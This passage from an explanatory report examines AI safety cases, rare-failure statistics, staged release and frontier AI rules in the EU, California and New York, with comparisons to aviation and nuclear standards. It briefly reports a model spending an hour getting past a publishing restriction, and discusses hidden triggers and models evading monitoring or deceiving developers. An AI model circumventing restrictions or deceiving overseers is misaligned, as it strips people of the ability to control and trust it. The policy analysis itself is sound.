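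OpenAI's guidelines meet part of the objection by requiring an argument before and during training. However, the comparison with aircraft works better for the software around a model than for the model itself. An engineer can show why a 30-day delay prevents immediate loss of photos, but a developer who chooses training data can't yet show in similar detail which rare failures the model will have. Better decisions during training should still reduce the risk, but they are weak evidence for a failure rate of one in 10 million.

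### MIRI's charge of unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety policies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or described a process for estimating its probability. They want developers to estimate the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it, and failing to protect against it adequately, as well as the risk that remains after every protection is in place.

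One example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, in which the company promised a compelling case that no threat left out of its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Yet Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive models, because it considered their persuasive ability too poorly understood. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding is a reason to estimate high uncertainty and doesn't justify leaving a risk out.

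The danger of leaving out unknown risks is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a safety case supports a failure rate of one in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed something and the real rate is one in 10,000. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000011

or about 11 times the stated rate. More testing of the known failures could remove less than a tenth of this total, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the case is wrong.

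Nobody can measure that 1%, and a guess of 10% would make the expected rate almost ten times higher again. Collman and colleagues reply that engineers should give a number even when it is a guess, then revise it as they learn more. Critics can then see the assumption behind the decision, even if they dispute the number. This argument supports publishing such estimates but gives little reason to rely on them for severe harms. The safety case depends much less on the guess where a developer can check outputs or limit damage.

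Some of the review is out of date because OpenAI has replaced the policy that Collman and colleagues examined. Under the newer version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but that phrase leaves unclear how much risk may remain.

### The developers' reply and staged release

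OpenAI accepts that its safety cases fall short of those in aviation and nuclear power. It says this is because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. The practical response is to release a model in stages, exposing it to more people and systems as evidence accumulates.

The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes OpenAI's three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and external release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests it partly by replaying records of past internal coding tasks. Staff use then helps OpenAI decide whether to release the model externally, and outside organizations also test the most capable models. OpenAI gives access to some stronger abilities in cybersecurity and biology only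 to users it has vetted.

If *n* conversations pass without a severe failure, the 3/*n* bound still allows three failures in the next *n*, or 30 if the next stage is ten times as large. The number stays within three only if each new stage is no larger than all the earlier ones combined. A developer that starts with 10,000 conversations would then need to double the running total 17 times to reach a billion.

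This works well for wrong refunds, where the company can tolerate a few failures and learn from them, but not for a harm that must not happen even once. Staff also use a model differently from the public, and an attacker who knows a trigger can wait for the full release. Failures can also be large even when few people use the model. During staff use, OpenAI's models can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code and internal systems, and OpenAI describes the move to this stage as a large change in risk. Still, limited use can reveal what tests miss, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

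### Questions for a reviewer

- Which severe harms does the case cover, and which support does it use for each? Could one event defeat two supports at once?
- If the developer claims that the model lacks an ability, who tried to bring that ability out? What tools did they use, and how many attempts did they make?
- Where did the test conversations come from? What can people ask this model to do that they couldn't ask of the system in the logs?
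- How far does each forecast extend beyond the test, and how large were the errors when somebody checked that method over a similar range?
- What exactly does each automatic check verify, and which harmful outputs would pass it?
- Can the model change anything that a check or limit depends on, such as a phone number, a permission or a log?
- How much harm could occur in total before somebody notices and stops the system?
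- What probability does the developer give to the argument itself being wrong, and what rate of harm would follow if it were?
- Who tried to refute the case, were they free to publish their objections, and what did the developer change because of them?
- Which result in the next stage of release would make the developer stop, and who has the authority to stop it?

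## What laws and standards require, and what they should

Only a law can oblige a developer to answer these questions from a reviewer. As of December 2026, four texts matter most for advanced models: two from the European Union, one from California and one from New York. None sets a maximum rate for severe failures.

The EU's AI Act is a 2024 law whose strictest product rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026 according to Cooley, postponed those rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a voluntary guide to the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable models, which began in August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview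 of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce those duties from August 2026, including by recalling models.

The US Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), so for now the states set the rules. A federal bill drafted in June would override state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). California's SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

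| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on rare, severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Applies from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products | Systems "as resilient as possible" |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are enforceable | Risks the developer can justify as acceptable, with a margin |
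| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A published plan, risk assessments and incident reports |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports |

### Accuracy and robustness in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must declare how accurate the system is and by what measure. The declared accuracy is a typical-case figure, so a system that judges 98% of 100,000 job applications correctly can be declared 98% accurate even if it wrongly rejects all 50 applicants with an unusual kind of diploma.

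The article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but it sets no maximum failure rate. A system that fails once in 100 times might comply if nobody could make it more reliable. The article also calls for measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Since no search can show that a model has no backdoor, this requirement can only be a duty to take precautions.

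Article 9 comes closer to setting a numerical limit. Providers must test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose themselves beforehand. They must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. This includes a customer asking a billing chatbot for medical advice, but not a one-in-ten-million failure on an ordinary billing question, which involves no misuse. The provider must consider that failure only if it is a "known" or "reasonably foreseeable" risk of normal use.

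### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must identify these risks, write scenarios for them, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it can define by training compute, elapsed time or new access for users.

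Under the Code, each company must write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as tiers of ability. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. None of the other three texts requires such a forecast. The forecast covers abilities, not behavior, and the measure that requires it doesn't require companies to compare it with what happened.

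The Code's evaluation duties do extend to the tail. Measure 3.2 calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior, as well as tests for known dangers. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how probable and how severe each harm is, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires the company to add a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later gains in the model's abilities, and people getting around safeguards.

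The Code doesn't set the size of this margin, and a margin that suits ordinary behavior can be far too small for the tail. The fourfold margin that covered almost all of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 is much smaller than the average error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts.

One of the Code's introductory recitals endorses the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. Under that principle, ignorance about the tail is a reason for more caution. But recitals guide interpretation and are not themselves commitments.

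### Disclosure in California and New York

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

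The law therefore doesn't cover many serious failures. If a chatbot's medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the deaths wouldn't count as a single incident, and medical advice isn't on the list either.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, assess risks and apply safeguards. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at each release. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A developer could comply even if it honestly published a high estimate of catastrophic risk, provided it followed a framework that allowed that risk.

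New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk in the amended text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. The amendment dropped an earlier ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The remaining requirements are somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the risks, and report a critical incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The state can also add reporting rules. By mid-November it had opened registration for developers and announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

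### What a developer can foresee

If a released model helps somebody build a weapon after reading a phrase that no test contained, the developer can argue that it couldn't have foreseen this, because a million test conversations showed nothing of the kind. The attorney general can reply that such a test can't rule out a failure rate of three in a million, and that researchers have been describing hidden triggers for years. The word "foreseeable" can apply to this particular failure, as the developer means it, or to this kind of failure, as the attorney general does.

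In negligence cases, American courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. This test favors the attorney general. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws, and it is uncertain how far the same reasoning applies to them.

"Material" is no clearer. A one in 10,000 chance per year of 10,000 deaths averages one death a year. People would disagree about whether that risk is material, because the event is very unlikely but would kill so many. Neither state law gives a probability that would settle the question.

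Under the narrow reading, a developer also benefits from searching less, because it will then foresee fewer risks. The Code of Practice partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to look for risks in published research, incident databases and their own training data, and to do the open-ended testing. Under the wider reading, a tail failure that the developer never observed can still be one it should have assessed.

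### How OpenAI interprets its duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's plan under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. It adopts the phrase "foreseeable and material" and applies it to cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and it leaves out the serious injuries that both state laws count.

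OpenAI interprets its duties strictly when assessing a model's abilities. It treats the result of a single effort to draw out those abilities as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of the model. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the threshold as crossed, as it did with Astra.

The framework is much vaguer about behavior. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in all four areas except manipulation, but publishes neither the estimates nor the level of risk it accepts. Its tiers mostly describe what a model can do rather than how often it will do it. Part of the definition of the highest loss-of-control tier is that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. A clean monitoring record would therefore be poor evidence that a model is below that tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control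 tiers exploratory.

OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. The list can cover a planned change, such as a new tool, but it will miss conditions that nobody foresaw. The framework partly makes up for this by requiring a new assessment after a serious incident, or when changes in a model's use materially increase the risk.

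### Why aircraft rules can demand one in a billion

Certification rules for large airliners require that any catastrophic system failure be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours, and that it not result from a single fault. The single-fault rule protects passengers against mistakes in the probability calculation. Under it, a manufacturer can't rely on one valve whose failure would bring down the plane, even if its engineers calculate that the valve will fail only once in a trillion hours.

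Engineers can't directly test a claim about a billion hours, so they build it from claims they can test. Suppose a plane has two control channels, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. About 300,000 failure-free hours would support that rate for one channel. If the channels fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, both will fail at least that often, which is 100 times the limit of once in a billion hours. Engineers therefore spend most of their effort studying the design to show that the channels share nothing important.

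This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same faults. DO-178C, the main aviation standard for software, specifies how thoroughly engineers must trace, review and test the code, rather than giving programs a failure rate. Its requirements are strictest where an error could be catastrophic.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment in industry, has four levels with numerical targets.

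| Level | Equipment that acts on demand: chance of failing when needed | Equipment in continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

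Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults. For design errors, including those in software, the standard prescribes methods for developing and checking the equipment. It also limits the level that engineers can claim for equipment without a backup, however good its calculated rate.

A language model has no separate channels whose failure rates an engineer could multiply, but the safeguards around it can resemble safety equipment. For example, a filter that misses 1% of an agent's harmful commands is at the border between levels 1 and 2. Testing the filter on 300 representative harmful commands without a miss would support that rate.

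### Firm guarantees for some harms, estimates for the rest

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that each combines firm requirements for certain events with probability estimates for others. A nuclear plant has to survive a broken coolant pipe together with the worst single failure of a safety system, however unlikely that combination is. Engineers also estimate the likelihood of thousands of accident sequences. This practice spread after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when several equipment faults and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict from fixed scenarios.

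Fields differ widely in how much they rely on probability estimates. Banks rely mostly on them and use fixed stress tests as a backstop. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, rejects probability estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them. Navy engineers do use them for new technology with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

Touzet and colleagues argue for the same combination in AI, with regulators demanding firm guarantees against the worst events. For other risks, they sketch one possible arrangement in which developers estimate probability and harm, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance.

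They write that the probability of some harms must be zero, but none of their examples achieves that. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff. This guarantees that it survives one specified fault, not that it never crashes. A firm guarantee for AI would also have to name the event it covers.

Touzet and colleagues accept that today's models can't meet their standard. Nobody can list a model's credible accidents in advance, as nuclear engineers do for a reactor. Models sometimes find ways around rules, and testers can't stage a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI systems. A regulator can already demand guarantees about the ordinary software around a model, such as a 30-day delay before deleted files disappear.

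### Published forecasts of ordinary misbehavior

The main proposals for regulation look quite different from one another when applied to the same case. Suppose an agent handles 10 million conversations a day. It shows familiar kinds of misbehavior in 20 of every 100,000, and its developer has forecast that rate well. The developer has also run 3 million realistic test conversations without a severe failure. The true rate of severe failures could still be as high as one in a million, or ten a day, and that bound doesn't cover failures caused by triggers missing from the test. The agent is very good at finding flaws in software, so nobody can put a useful limit on how bad its worst failure would be.

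A regulator could require developers to publish forecasts of ordinary misbehavior before release and measured rates afterward. OpenAI has shown that this is practical. The rule would also suit people who distrust detailed technical requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), for example, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for such requirements to keep up.

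The agent would pass easily. Its developer might forecast 20 cases and measure 23, and the published report would look excellent but contain no information about severe failures. Supporters of the rule can reply that failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a developer whose estimate of common failures is off by a factor of ten has little basis for claims about rare ones. That is a good reason to have the rule, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

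The regulator would need to choose the list of misbehaviors and check the graders. Otherwise, developers could forecast only rates that never change. The regulator should also compare each forecast with the guess that nothing has changed. For GPT-5.4, that guess did about as well as OpenAI's simulation.

### Numerical limits on severe failures

Each developer now decides how much risk is acceptable. A legal limit would give that decision to elected governments and apply equally to every company. If the limit were one severe failure in 10 million conversations, which is one a day for this agent, the developer would need about 30 million test conversations without a severe failure to show that it met the limit. It has run a tenth of that number and could probably afford to run the rest.

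Testing alone could not practically show that the agent meets a strict limit on catastrophes. Suppose the law allowed a one in 1,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. The agent has 3.65 billion conversations a year, so it would have to cause such an incident less than once in 3.65 trillion conversations. Showing this by testing alone would take about 11 trillion conversations without such an incident, or 3,000 years of the agent's traffic.

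Critics say that such a limit invites false precision, because a developer that can't measure the rate will choose assumptions that produce the required figure. Using broad bands of likelihood, as in a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that Touzet and colleagues describe, doesn't solve this, since a developer can pick the wrong band just as easily as the wrong number. A better reply to the critics, which Collman and colleagues give for safety cases, is that people can challenge a guess once it is written down. Still, a law shouldn't make approval depend on a figure that no feasible evidence could contradict. Numbers are more useful as limits on things testers can measure, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous command.

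The other complaint is that requirements about the tail amount to a ban. The one-in-a-billion rule would ban airliners too if test flights were the only evidence allowed. Manufacturers meet it through design, and the agent's developer could try to do the same by cutting the agent off from any system where it could cause a catastrophe. An agent that processes refunds would still be useful under that restriction. But this agent can also cause harm through text alone, by explaining to anyone how to exploit a flaw it has found. No known design makes that safe for every user, so a strict limit would probably rule out offering this ability to the public. People who think a catastrophe is a real possibility will approve of that result, while those who think it very unlikely will object that a useful product has been banned for lack of proof, and the test results can't show who is right.

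### Safeguards that depend on ability

We can tell that the agent can find flaws in software without knowing its failure rate. A law could require stronger safeguards because of that ability alone, such as identity checks for people who want help with security work and human approval before the agent runs risky commands. The agent's 3 million clean conversations would not exempt it. Blocking dangerous commands also works regardless of why the agent issued them. For an agent like this one, such a law is the only one of the four proposals that acts before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on an estimate of the tail.

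SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code already use thresholds of this kind, but let developers define them. A developer in a hurry has a reason to set its thresholds high, so a regulator would have to set them or have someone independent review them.

Companies can reasonably object to paying for safeguards on models that might never misbehave. But an unnecessary safeguard has a limited cost that is fairly easy to estimate, while the harm from a missing one may be neither limited nor easy to estimate. This argument is convincing for catastrophic harms but much less so for minor ones.

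Tests can detect an ability too late, as happened with Astra. This objection is harder to answer, because testing during training shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

Thresholds also miss harm that takes no special ability. The photo company's support agent could destroy a family's pictures without being dangerous under any of these laws. A threshold doesn't specify how well the safeguards have to work either, so the regulator would need to add a measurable requirement, perhaps modeled on the lower levels of IEC 61508. Attackers will look for whatever the filter misses, so the failure rate would need to be remeasured regularly.

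### Incident reports and the power to halt

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, who rated incident reporting and sharing security information the most effective of 27 measures, with 70–91% agreeing that they work. These ratings are opinions rather than measured results, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Reports can reveal failures that nobody predicted. If a failure occurs once at each of five companies, only an office that receives all five reports can notice the pattern.

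One objection is that a report comes after the harm. If the agent has ten severe failures a day and its developer does nothing, there could be 150 more in the 15 days that California allows for a report, or 30 more in the 72 hours that New York allows. If a single failure causes an irreversible catastrophe, a report by either deadline comes too late to prevent it.

Supporters reply that reports of near misses can warn of a catastrophe before it happens. Under the Code, a near miss can be a reason for a company to reassess its whole framework. The state laws mostly require death, injury or major damage before a developer has to report anything. They also require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past a restriction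 on publishing. This hurt nobody, and the laws would probably not have required a report. A broader definition of a reportable incident would help, although some catastrophes happen without a smaller version first.

Someone also needs the power to act on a report. The European Commission can recall a model. Neither state law explicitly empowers officials to halt a model because it is dangerous, though New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Stopping the agent would prevent later failures but not undo the first. No switch can stop copies of a model that anyone can download.

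Officials would need a rule for using this power, because halting an agent that millions of people rely on also does harm. Suppose the law tolerates an average of one severe failure a day and requires a halt after five in a single day. If the agent's true rate were exactly one a day and its failures were independent, officials would halt it by mistake about once every nine months. If the true rate were ten a day, there would be a 97% chance that they would halt it on the first day. Both figures assume somebody notices every failure on the day it happens.
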